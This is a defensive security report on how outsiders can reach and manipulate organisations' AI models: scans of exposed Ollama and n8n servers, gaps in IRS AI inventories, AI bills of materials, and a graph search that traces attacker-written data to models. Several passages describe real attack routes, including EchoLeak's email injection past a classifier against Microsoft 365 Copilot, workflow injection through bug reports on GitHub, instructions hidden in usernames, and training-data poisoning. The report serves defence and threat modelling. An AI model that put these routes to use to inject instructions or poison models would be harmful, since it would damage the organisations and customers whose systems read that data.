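The headline total includes software that may be unrelated to language models. Jupyter and FastAPI make up 9% of the matches, but people use them for all kinds of data analysis and web services, respectively. Some signatures also look weak. The one for Jan combines a common port with the page title "Jan", which is also a first name and an abbreviation for January.

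Several matches can also belong to the same deployment. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 entries under a single web domain that led to just two IP addresses. They think such clusters come from automated hosting that copies the same setup many times.

If the samples are representative, about 125,000 Ollama services would have responded to a stranger, compared with only about 8,000 for all the other tested programs combined. Most of the chat interfaces were visible but did not respond to direct requests. Only 57% of the sampled Ollama services responded to a request to generate text, which suggests that a stranger could have used the models on about 89,000 Ollama services. The function for downloading another model onto the server responded in 67% of the sample, and the function for deleting one responded in 28%. An outsider who can use the delete function may be able to remove the owner's model,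 which is a more direct attack than crafting inputs for it.

### Does Ollama accept outside connections by default?

Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default and without authentication. The security firm SentinelLABS and Censys contradict this in *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026. They write that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, at the local address 127.0.0.1, and that an owner has to change one setting to open it to the internet.

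SentinelLABS is probably right about the network setting, since it names both the default address and the change that overrides it. Hou and colleagues seem to have treated two separate defaults as one. Ollama doesn't require a password, so once someone has changed the address, anyone who finds the server can use it. The owner may be unaware of the change, because ready-made installation packages can come with the setting already altered. An organisation therefore can't assume that its Ollama servers are private just because the default setting is.

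### 175,000 hosts over 293 days

SentinelLABS and Censys counted only Ollama hosts. In 293 days of scanning, they saw 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were online at any one time. Observations averaged about 25,000 a day. The 23,000 persistent hosts appeared about 240 times each on average, which fits a scanner that checks every host roughly once a day. If the scanner did check that often, about 25,000 Ollama hosts were reachable on a typical day.

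This count is hard to reconcile with the 125,000 responding Ollama services that Hou and colleagues' sample implies for April 2025. The fivefold gap arises partly because one host can account for many entries in a search engine. Decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, could inflate either count. The gap is large enough that any single figure for exposed Ollama servers is probably best treated as rough.

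Many of the hosts probably don't belong to organisations. When SentinelLABS sorted them by network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Under a different classification, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud providers. In each case, the researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the hosts. These totals count a hobbyist's computer the same as a company's server. They may also count one computer as several hosts, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

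SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to ask other software to run code or fetch data. It considers exposed hosts with tools the most serious risk it found. But a host can advertise tool calling even if nobody has connected any tools to it. The damage a host could do also depends on its permissions, which a scan from outside mostly can't detect.

### Reconciling the Censys counts for 2026

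Censys's annual report covers a wider range of AI software. For the latest edition, Censys counted 267,915 IP addresses with AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 in October 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). A preview of the same report gave higher figures for both dates (Censys, 2026).

| Version | Products covered | October 2025 | July 2026 | Growth |
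|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 43 | about 183,000 | over 294,000 | 61% |
| Final report | 44 | 164,088 | 267,915 | 63% |
| Change | +1 | −10% | −9% | |

Censys cut both figures by about a tenth, so the growth rate barely changed. The most likely reason is that it removed addresses it had misidentified, since the list of products didn't get shorter; the final one has one more. Censys made that kind of correction elsewhere in the same report. Cybersecurity Dive's article on the preview gives 138,000 exposed industrial control systems, which Censys later reduced to 134,000 after deciding that some of the devices weren't real. But its note on that correction doesn't mention AI software. The final figures are the better ones to use, though a revision of this size within months gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

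n8n, a program for automating tasks across applications, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses, or 43%. It can pass data to and from AI models, but people also use it for automation that involves no AI, so the 63% growth doesn't mean that organisations put 63% more models online. The next most common product is OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels.

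OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase since October. Its developers released the first version with a control panel on 5 January 2026, so it contributed nothing to the October count. Without it, growth would have been around 30%. Its count also changes quickly. Censys saw two exposed panels six days after the release and 85,478 by 7 April, well above the number in the final report.

Counts can also rise because scanning companies start searching for a new kind of service. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to data and software. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 such services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began searching for them, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Some of the added servers were probably new, but most of the increase over those eight days must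 have come from Censys finding servers that were already online.

Results from different search engines are even harder to compare. Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 matches in FOFA for 15 programs in 2025, while Censys counted 267,915 IP addresses in its own data for 44 programs in 2026. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't show a decline, because the two studies looked for different software and counted different things.

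### Models that scans can't see

A scanner can only recognise software that identifies itself. If it connects to a bank's website, it receives a web page with no sign that a fraud model scores payments. If it connects to a company's mail server, it receives the mail software's greeting, which doesn't show what filter or assistant reads the messages afterwards. A customer chatbot often runs on a model provider's servers, so a scan of the company's own addresses finds only the website where the chatbot appears.

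Wider scanning would not fix this, because the missing information isn't in the replies that scanners receive. Hinton (2026) notes in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that Censys already scans all public addresses in IPv4, the older and still widely used system of internet addresses.

Many of the best-documented attacks involve models that an internet search for Ollama or n8n servers would not find. These include ID.me's face recognition, Gmail's spam classifier, Proofpoint's email filter and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which all received attackers' material through an ordinary product or an inbox. An organisation can search its own addresses for servers it has forgotten, but it would learn almost nothing about its mail filter or CV screener from a clean result.

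For the same reason, scans can't show what share of deployed models outsiders can reach. They don't count the models that stayed hidden, and no one can estimate that number from the survey's "about a third", because the survey covered different models and a different kind of access.

### Reachable servers and manipulable models

A reachable server may not contain a model. Hinton points out that most of the AI infrastructure in the Censys count is supporting software, such as databases and the gateways that pass requests to models. A reachable server may also require a password. Hou and colleagues got a response from only 2 of the 381 Open WebUI services they sampled, even though FOFA listed all of them as public.

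In the Censys report, researchers could read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and about three quarters of those servers ran a version with at least one critical software flaw. The researchers did not try to exploit the flaws, some of which need particular settings to work. An attacker who exploited one would break into the server, not manipulate a model through its inputs.

Such a break-in could still affect models, because n8n stores the passwords and keys for the services it connects. An intruder might be able to change what a model reads or what happens to its output. LiteLLM, a gateway to several model providers, carries a similar risk. Censys reports that a single compromised LiteLLM server reveals the keys for every provider it uses. It also found that the number of exposed servers almost doubled in nine months and that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in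 the software. An organisation would normally deal with both problems by updating the software and closing the port, without examining any model.

An Ollama server that generates text for anyone exposes its model, and a stranger who writes the whole prompt can usually steer the answer. If only the stranger sees that answer, they gain free computing but haven't manipulated anyone else's result. SentinelLABS expects criminals to use such servers to write spam and phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity.

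The risk is greater if the server can also search private documents. SentinelLABS found hosts with combinations of models that suggest retrieval-augmented generation, though it did not confirm what data the hosts held. An outsider might not need prompt injection to get private information from such a server, and could just ask it to summarise a project roadmap.

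## How does an organisation find every model it runs?

Scans from outside can't detect a mail filter or a CV screener, so an organisation has to look for such models internally. Its first list will probably be incomplete. The best public evidence of this comes from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has listed its uses of AI since 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, audited that list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

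The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 in its internal inventory by June 2025. Much of the growth was new work, but 43 uses had begun before August 2022 and only entered the inventory in 2023 or later. Adding those to the original 10 gives 53, so the first list held about a fifth of the uses then under way. Part of the gap is due to government rules rather than careless searching, since the government changed its definition of AI and let agencies leave sensitive uses off the published list.

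### What inventories leave out

Organisations can easily miss models inside software they buy because they choose a service for what it does, not how it works. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, but IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me used AI to do this. ID.me's models were missing from the inventory until GAO raised the matter in June 2025, by which time fraudsters had already attacked the service.

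Models run by outside providers are hard to find because the organisation has no model file or special hardware for them, and may not need a new contract. A developer can add a language model to an application with a few lines of code that send text to a provider and receive the answer. Staff can also start using a chatbot or a browser extension without telling anyone.

Retired models may still be running. Suppose a bank replaces its fraud model but keeps the old one online because a partner's app still depends on it. An attacker who finds the old address can query a model that nobody monitors. The IRS inventory labelled nine uses as retired and 14 as paused, but GAO thought the true numbers might be higher after the 2025 job cuts. Officials said the remaining staff might struggle to tell which projects were still active.

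A model that feeds another model often has no entry of its own in an inventory. One model might translate a customer's complaint, a second rate its urgency and a third draft the reply, while the inventory lists a single "complaints assistant". The IRS lists use cases, each of which can contain several models. GAO objected to one entry that covered two tools for programmers, one that translated code and one that answered questions about it. The IRS replied that both served the same scenario. GAO's approach seems better for assessing exposure, because two tools in one workflow can read different material.

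An inventory can also miss models because its definition excludes them. Under federal guidance, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. The toy spam filter is a regression model, so an inventory for finding manipulable models should include simple ones, even if official reporting rules don't require it.

### Asking teams and reading contracts

Asking teams what they use takes little effort and is usually the best way to learn what a model is for and who is responsible for it. But it misses anything people don't know about or don't think the question covers. In the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit, for example, officials left out AI tools that gather online information for criminal cases, partly because they found the rules on commercial tools unclear. They later planned to add seven more uses. Questions about tasks probably work better than questions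 about AI. A manager who answers no to "Do you use AI?" may answer yes to "Does any software sort, score, read or write things for you?"

Procurement records can reveal models that their users don't recognise as models. About 80% of the IRS's listed AI uses involved some contracting. IRS procurement officials warned GAO that a keyword search could miss models, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. But an official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible. The procurement officials had used terms from government guidance without asking the agency's AI team for better ones, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Contract searches also miss free tools, and a supplier may add a model in an update years after the customer signed.

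### Searching code, cloud accounts and registries

A program that uses a model normally loads a known software library, opens a model file or contains a provider's web address. Engineers can search all the organisation's code for these traces. This is the most direct way to find models that feed other models, because the code shows where each input comes from and where the output goes. The search misses bought software whose source code the organisation doesn't have, and workflows that staff build in tools such as n8n without writing a program. It also finds abandoned experiments, so someone has to check which models are still running.

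Cloud accounts show what is running on rented servers. A model registry, a catalogue in which developers store trained models and their versions, shows what the organisation has built. Comparing the two can reveal a retired model that is still online, because the cloud account will list a working endpoint for a version the registry marks as withdrawn. Neither source covers models on an employee's laptop or in a cloud account that a department opened with its own payment card.

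### Traffic, bills, keys and internet addresses

Network logs record which outside addresses the organisation's computers contact, so they can reveal calls to model providers, including calls nobody approved. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the logs may show that a server contacted a provider 4,000 times yesterday but not what it sent. They don't show models that run on the organisation's own machines, models that employees use from phones on mobile networks, or models that a supplier calls from its own servers. The IRS, for example, could have logged all its traffic and still not learned how ID.me checked faces.

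Bills and key records help connect those calls to a project. A key is a password that a program uses to identify itself to a provider, and the provider can often report when each key was last used. An old key with recent activity may belong to a prototype that everyone thought had ended. But the organisation gets no bill for free accounts or for subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. An invoice may also show a shared platform but not the models on it. IRS officials told GAO that some spending, such as on platforms for processing large volumes of data, can't be traced to one use of AI.

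Scanning the organisation's own internet addresses finds forgotten Ollama or n8n servers, but not models behind an ordinary website or mailbox. It also requires a full list of addresses, which the organisation may not have. The chief executive of Censys told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before staff began building AI applications.

### Estimating how many models are still missing

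No search can prove that a list is complete, but the overlap between two searches gives a rough idea. Suppose interviews find 40 models, network logs find 30, and 20 appear in both. The logs found half of the models that the interviews had found. If they also found half of all the models, there are 60 in total. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each search found and $m$ is the number both found. The two searches have found 50 different models here, so about 10 are still missing.

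Ecologists use this method to count fish, and it assumes that being caught once doesn't change a fish's chance of being caught again. This assumption fails for models because prominent ones are more likely to turn up in both searches, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also can't count models that one of the searches could never find, such as those on a supplier's servers. An organisation should treat the result as a minimum.

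### Measured gaps in official inventories

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the IRS's entries, almost half of the inventory. Over a quarter of the entries didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly 10% lacked the project's status or stage of development. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, when the team that ran them lost more than three quarters of its staff. GAO checked for missing fields and inconsistent dates but doesn't report whether entries named the right input sources, so its findings provide little direct evidence of whether outsiders can manipulate the models.

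Other agencies have had similar trouble. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses of AI.

Even a good inventory goes out of date quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 reported AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Some of this increase may come from agencies finding older models, as the IRS did. Published lists also understate the total. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses when its internal inventory had 107.

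### How much AI do staff use without approval?

Public audits of inventories don't measure employees' use of AI through personal accounts, so the most detailed recent figures come from Akamai, a vendor that sells tools to control it. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company it has acquired, employees held 47% of their AI conversations through personal accounts.

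Some employees also signed in with a company email address but used a personal subscription. Their conversations made up 14.4% of all conversations according to Akamai's text, but 14.4% of those under a company address according to its chart. About 62% of conversations therefore took place outside company licences if the text is right, or 55% if the chart is. The chart seems more likely to be right, because its two categories add up to 100%.

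Some employers may allow personal accounts, and a few heavy users produce much of the activity, so these figures don't show that half of employees break the rules. The average user had 36 conversations, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. Akamai doesn't say how many organisations it covered. They were LayerX customers, and companies that buy a monitoring tool may differ from others.

Browser extensions are probably the more serious gap for an assessor. An employee who types a question into a chatbot controls most of what it reads, but an extension may read whatever page is open, including text and emails that outsiders wrote. Akamai reports AI extensions in the browsers of 18% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees and 10% at larger ones. It rated the permissions requested by 73% of these extensions as high or critical. Approving a few popular products wouldn't solve the problem,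 because fewer than 5% of employees used each application outside the ten most popular, and many unapproved tools therefore have only a handful of users.

### What an inventory record needs

An organisation can't assess a model's exposure to manipulation from its name and purpose. The IRS files a tool for reviewing job applicants' CVs under "operational efficiency", alongside tools that answer employees' IT questions, even though outsiders write the CVs. The record for each model therefore has to list every input source and who can write to it. The table shows an example entry for an invoice assistant at an invented manufacturer.

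| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Purpose | Read invoices and draft payments |
| Version | Provider's language model, release of 3 September 2026; company instructions, version 14 |
| Input: invoice mailbox | Anyone who can send email can write to it |
| Input: supplier file | Purchasing staff can write to it, and suppliers can edit their own details through a portal |
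| Input: purchase orders | Only purchasing staff can write to them |
| Input: fraud score | Comes from the fraud model, which reads the same invoices |
| Training and retraining data | Provider's original data unknown; each month the company retrains the model on invoices that clerks have corrected |
| Outputs and their consumers | Draft payments go to the payment system; summaries go to clerks; totals go to the spending-forecast model |
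| Permissions | Can read all four inputs and create draft payments; can't release money |
| Last review | 12 November 2026 |

The mailbox is plainly open to outsiders, but the record also shows less obvious routes. Suppliers can edit the supplier file, although it looks internal. An attacker may be able to influence the fraud score by changing the invoice, even though the score comes from the company's own software. The monthly retraining uses outsiders' invoices as training data. The forecast model receives numbers that originally came from an outsider's email, so its own record should list that source.

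Each entry's owner should be a role rather than a named person, because people leave. During the 2025 cuts, IRS officials had difficulty answering questions about their contracts after the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left. The review date matters because a model's exposure can change quickly. IRS policy requires teams to check their entries at least once a year and whenever something makes them inaccurate. Teams should also check a model's exposure whenever it gets a new input, permission or version.

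### Do AI bills of materials record live inputs?

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and their data because AI is software. If a supplier provides one, the customer can learn about the models inside a product instead of guessing from the contract.

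The two main formats are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7. Developers can record a model's training data in some detail in both formats. Neither format has a standard field for who can write to a model's live inputs, although CycloneDX comes fairly close to having one.

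CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a complete example record for a text-to-speech model. The record names the older model this one is based on and links to the training dataset, which would help someone checking for poisoning. It describes the live input only by its format, "string", meaning text, so a reader can't tell whether that text comes from the company's own writers or from anyone on the internet.

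According to CycloneDX, an organisation can use a separate section of the file, for services, to record a service's address, whether it requires authentication, whether data crosses a trust boundary and which way each type of data flows. The invoice company could record there that its mail service passes outside data to the model, but it would have to write "anyone who can send email" in a custom property.

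According to SPDX, its AI profile, a set of fields for AI systems, covers architecture, training data, performance and dependencies, while a separate dataset profile covers where data came from. SPDX's *AI* page for version 3.0.1 sets only two conformance rules specific to the AI profile, both about licences, so a record can satisfy them without naming any live input. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate with new profiles for services and operations. The service profile covers deployment settings and usage data, which should make running systems easier to describe.

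Government guidance is more explicit about inputs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes a "system data flow" element in its voluntary list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. It suggests recording the input and output endpoints, the source and destination of data, and any outside services the system uses, including web searches. An organisation that filled this in carefully would know where the invoice assistant's data came from, but would still need to find out who could alter that data at the source.

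A bill of materials can also be valid but badly incomplete. Ecma International's CycloneDX standard requires only two top-level fields, the format's name and its version number, and makes the list of components optional. Authors can mark the list as complete, incomplete or unknown, but that label is only their own declaration. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations raised their recommended minimum for all software from seven fields to 17, but added no way to detect omissions (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). A customer who receives a bill of materials therefore still has reason to ask the supplier which features use a model.

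CycloneDX 2.0 should bring these files closer to the inventory record. CycloneDX announced it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It adds trust boundaries and data flows for whole systems, and it lets organisations record what an agent may do separately from what it has done. For the invoice assistant, a file could state that the model may only draft payments and then list any payments it released.

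## How can an organisation tell whether an attacker's data reaches a model?

An inventory record lists a model's direct inputs, but outsiders' data often passes through several other systems before it reaches a model. To trace that data, an organisation can join its records into a directed graph, a diagram of nodes connected by arrows. Each node is a source of data, a store, a processing step or a model, and an arrow from A to B means B receives data from A. The organisation follows the arrows from every node that outsiders can write to, and any model it reaches is exposed.

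### The search

1. Draw a node for each source, store, processing step and model, and an arrow for each flow of data.
2. Mark every node whose content someone outside the organisation can choose or alter, and put these nodes on a list.
3. Take the oldest node off the list and follow each arrow out of it. If the node at the other end has no mark, mark it and add it to the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty.
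5. Report every marked model as exposed.

Computer scientists call this breadth-first search. It handles each node and each arrow at most once, so with $V$ nodes and $E$ arrows its running time is proportional to $V+E$. The search still finishes if the graph contains a loop, such as when an assistant saves drafts in the same mailbox it reads, because it marks each node only once. A computer can search thousands of nodes in well under a second, so nearly all the work is in drawing the graph.

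Step 3 treats models like any other node, so a marked model passes its mark on to whatever uses its output. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this rule in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. GitHub is a site where developers share code, and many projects there use a language model to read bug reports from strangers. The researchers' tool, TaintAWI, marks the strangers' text and tracks where it goes. It found 496 exploitable cases with the rule and only 103 without it, because in the other 393 the attacker's text reached a later script through the model's output.

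The nodes that outsiders can write to aren't always obvious. nccdavid describes an application that joins a customer's username, account balance and question into one prompt. Customers choose their own usernames, so an attacker can put instructions in one. A model's data can also come from a source that another organisation owns. Reddit users once pretended to be excited about Glorbo, a World of Warcraft character they had invented, and a website that used a model to turn Reddit threads into articles published one about Glorbo.

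It makes sense to draw an arrow when in doubt, because a missing arrow can hide an exposed model, while an unnecessary one takes an assessor some time to check. The exception is a large shared store. If a company draws its whole data warehouse as one node, a single field that customers fill in makes every model that reads from the warehouse look exposed. Drawing each table or field as its own node avoids this.

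### What cuts a path

An assessor can delete an arrow only if something guarantees that outsiders can't send anything harmful along it. A filter that looks for bad content doesn't guarantee this. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the malicious email got past a classifier built to catch prompt injection. nccdavid calls such measures "soft" controls, along with models that monitor other models for suspicious behaviour, and considers none of them particularly strong.

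Reducing the input to a small fixed set of values can cut the path from an attacker to a model. For example, ordinary code might check that the output of an email sorter is one of six department names, such as "claims" or "renewals", and reject anything else. The next system then receives only about 2.6 bits of information ($\log_2 6$), too little to carry an instruction. This stops prompt injection, but the attacker may still be able to choose which of the six names arrives, so the path is completely cut only if every value is harmless in an attacker's hands. A customer's preferred language for letters is probably harmless, but a field that can be set to "approved" or "rejected" isn't.

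Identity checks block a path if they keep outsiders from writing to it. In the GitHub study, 881 automated tasks had a path from a stranger's text to a model or a later script, and the researchers judged that a check on identity or permissions blocked 362 of these. Most of these checks used a list of people allowed to start the model. A list with a wildcard that admits everyone doesn't keep outsiders out, and the researchers found one in a task run by OpenAI's Codex project.

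Some of the checks they accepted control who starts the model but not who wrote the text it reads. For example, a project may run the model on a bug report only after a trusted member has labelled it. This makes an attack harder, but the stranger's text still reaches the model, and the member may not notice hidden instructions. An assessor looking for exposed models should keep the arrow for this path and record the check beside it. The same applies to any human review.

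### An insurer with seven models

Suppose an insurer runs seven models. Two have public front ends: a chatbot on the website, and a damage estimator that turns photos from the customer app into a repair cost. The other five are internal:

- An email sorter sends incoming mail to the right department.
- A staff assistant reads employees' mailboxes and answers their questions.
- A fraud scorer rates each claim using the damage estimate and the claim form, which customers post and clerks type into a database.
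- A staffing forecast uses call counts to predict how many people the call centre needs.
- A temperature model controls the cooling in the machine room using the insurer's own sensors.

The graph for live inputs has 17 nodes and 12 arrows:

- Chat box → **chatbot**
- Photo upload → **damage estimator** → claims database → **fraud scorer**
- Claim forms → claims database
- Incoming email → **email sorter** → staff mailboxes → **staff assistant**
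- Phone line → call log → hourly counter → **staffing forecast**
- Temperature sensors → **temperature model**

Outsiders can write to the chat box, photo upload, claim forms, incoming email and phone line. The search follows one arrow from each of these and marks the chatbot, the damage estimator, the claims database, the email sorter and the call log. The next round marks the fraud scorer, the staff mailboxes and the hourly counter, and the round after that marks the staff assistant and the staffing forecast. The list is then empty, and only the temperature sensors and the temperature model are unmarked. Six of the seven models are exposed, although only two have public front ends.

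The graph also shows that one customer can supply both of the fraud scorer's inputs. A fraudster can exaggerate the damage consistently in the photo and on the form, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a claim is honest.

The insurer should record the identity checks, the volume an outsider can send, the delay and the feedback for each path rather than for each model, because the fraud scorer has two paths with different limits. The volume an outsider can send along a path is the smallest volume limit at any step, and the total delay is the sum of the delays at each step.

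| Path to | Identity check on the author | Volume | Delay | Feedback to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | None | Thousands of messages a day | Seconds | The full reply |
| Damage estimator | Customer login | 10 photos per claim | Seconds | A repair cost in pounds |
| Email sorter | None | Thousands of emails a day | Seconds | A reply that shows which department got the email |
| Staff assistant | None | Thousands of emails a day | Until an employee asks a question | Usually none |
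| Fraud scorer, through the form | Policy number | A few claims a year | Days | Payment or a request for evidence |
| Fraud scorer, through the photo | Customer login | 10 photos per claim | Days | The same, plus the repair cost |
| Staffing forecast | None | As many calls as the lines can take | A week | Waiting times |

### A separate run for training data

To poison a model, an attacker needs a path to its training data, so the insurer must run the search a second time to cover that data. The second run keeps the marks from the live run, because training sets often consist of old live inputs, and adds an arrow from each training set to the model trained on it.

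Suppose the insurer retrains the email sorter on messages that staff have moved to another department, the fraud scorer on past claims and the staffing forecast on past call counts. Outsiders' data reaches all three training sets. The damage estimator is trained on customers' photos and garages' repair bills. Garages didn't appear in the first graph because they never send anything to the live estimator. But if a group of them overcharged for one kind of dent, they could push up future estimates. The chatbot and the staff assistant run on a provider's language model, and the insurer doesn't know what that model was trained on. It should record "unknown" instead of treating the training data as safe. The temperature model was trained only on sensor data, so it stays unexposed.

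A data supplier also counts as an outsider. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance written for Microsoft's engineers, gives the example of a company that trains its models on oil prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can poison the models without touching the company's own systems.

Even a careful assessor can miss a training source. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* assesses the threats to a hobby project, a public website that recognises pictures of huskies. The model doesn't learn from pictures that visitors upload, so the article marks poisoning by upload as not applicable. The training pictures came from Bing's image search. The article's list of significant threats includes tampering with those pictures in transit from Bing or on the project's disk, but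 not publishing misleading husky pictures for Bing to find. On a diagram of the system, an arrow from the web to the training set would have made that route easier to see.

### The staffing forecast: reach with little influence

The search shows that outsiders' data reaches the staffing forecast, but not how much they can change it. Suppose the forecast for next Monday is the average number of calls on the past eight Mondays:

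$$F = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} C_i$$

Someone who makes $k$ extra calls on one Monday raises the forecast by $k/8$. If each employee handles 50 calls a day, an attacker needs 400 extra calls to put one more person on the rota, and the effect lasts eight weeks. The model receives only the number of calls, not what callers say. Callers can't easily reduce that number, so an attacker would struggle to leave the call centre short of staff this way, and could do so more directly by flooding the lines on the day.

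The staff assistant is also three arrows away from an outsider, but a single email can carry any instruction the attacker likes. The length of a path is therefore a poor guide to influence. How much of the attacker's content survives each step matters more, and the hourly counter removes everything except a number.

### Microsoft's questions and Shostack's criticism

Threat modelling is the established practice of working out, usually before release, how someone could attack a system. Marshall and colleagues adapted it to machine learning as a list of questions for security reviews, several of which correspond to parts of the graph. Reviewers can identify nodes to mark by asking whether a model trains on data from users and who can contribute to its data sets. Asking whether the team has defined a well-formed input, and what happens to any other input, helps to show whether a step cuts a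 path. The list also covers feedback, with a question about whether the model returns raw confidence scores.

One of their less obvious questions is whether a customer or partner could build its own service on top of the model. If the insurer let a broker put the damage estimator in the broker's app, the login would identify the broker, not the person who took the photo, so the graph would need a new source for the broker's customers.

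Marshall and colleagues ask far more about the sources of training data than about the sources of live inputs. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, and they wrote before companies connected language models to mailboxes. A team could answer their questions about the staff assistant correctly and still not notice that outsiders write much of its input.

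Soon after the guidance came out, Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, reviewed it in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). He argues that asking whether a model trains on user-supplied inputs, for example, amounts to asking whether the team drew a diagram that includes the training data. He also examines an example from a companion Microsoft document, in which an attacker changes a diagnosis by adding noise to an X-ray image, supposedly without special privileges. When Shostack sketched the system, he found that an attacker could alter a copy of the image but would need permission to write it back to the hospital's store. The image store therefore has no mark in the graph, and the attacker would have to break in first.

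Shostack is also puzzled by Microsoft's advice to change how teams view trust boundaries, which he reads as just advice to include the boundaries around training data with all the others. He worries that a list of review questions encourages teams to wait until the end of a project, so he would ask the questions earlier and in the future tense. He also adds a question about what the team will do each time it takes on a new data source. That question would be especially useful here, because one new source can expose a model and everything that uses its output.

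Microsoft's current guidance is closer to what Shostack wanted. *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends drawing a data flow diagram, labelling each arrow with the type of data and marking trust boundaries with dashed lines. It says that data crossing a boundary may need to be checked or blocked. *Complete AI threat modeling* adds the parts specific to language models: how the software assembles the prompt, what the model keeps in memory, which tools it can use, what outside data it takes in and where people approve its actions.

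Teams then usually go through the diagram and discuss what could go wrong at each point. Microsoft's six-part checklist, STRIDE, covers threats such as tampering and false identity, and Microsoft's software can generate a list of threats automatically. It generated 96 for the husky website, many of them repetitive. The search produces only a list of exposed models, but it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of an attack.

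A team that relied only on either of two pieces of Microsoft's advice could miss an exposed model. The first is to limit a session mainly to the system under development and whatever connects to it directly. A team that did this for the staffing forecast would find an internal counter but miss the phone line two steps beyond it. The limit is sensible for a two-hour meeting, but someone has to join the separate diagrams afterwards. The second, from Microsoft's guidance on AI applications, is to start with what needs protecting. An insurer that did this might never examine its email sorter, which holds nothing valuable but passes strangers' text to the staff assistant.

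nccdavid's method for NCC Group, called Models-As-Threat-Actors, starts from the model instead. It assumes that anyone whose data reaches a language model can influence it, and treats the model itself as a possible attacker. The assessor then looks at everything the model can read or do. This works well alongside the search, which finds the models an outsider can reach but says nothing about what lies beyond the last arrow. For the insurer's staff assistant, the assessor would list every mailbox and file it can open and every message it can send. The method is less informative for the staffing forecast, where assuming that callers control the model greatly overstates what they can do.

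### Attack graphs that include break-ins

The search assumes that outsiders write only where the system lets them. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They extended MulVAL, a program that works out how an intruder could move through a network, to cover attacks on machine learning. The nodes in its graphs are facts, such as "the attacker can query this model", and rules connect them. An attack is possible only when all its preconditions hold, but any one way of achieving a precondition is enough.

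Bitton and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented company whose model serves customers over the internet and retrains every hour. The program found two ways to make the model misclassify an input. An attacker can query the model until it misclassifies one. The attacker can also exploit a flaw in the web server to reach the database of training data, then exploit a second flaw there to poison the model. The simple search would miss the second route unless the assessor had marked the database as writable.

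They estimate the risk of each route by multiplying its impact by the probability of each step:

| Route | Probability of each step | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Breaking in and poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

The company should therefore deal with the querying route first. But this ranking depends on a number that the paper gives inconsistently. An attack with "low" performance has a probability of 0.35 in the example but 0.71 in the paper's equation. With 0.71, the risk of the poisoning route would be 0.2, the same as the querying route's. The researchers probably intended 0.35, since an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. Even so, a company shouldn't base its priorities on small differences between such scores.

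Bitton and colleagues also scored how severe different attacks are in general. Eight experts compared attributes in pairs, such as which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get. The program prompted experts to revise answers that contradicted each other, and the researchers then averaged the resulting weights. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call strong. Agreement among experts does not show that the scores predict real attacks.

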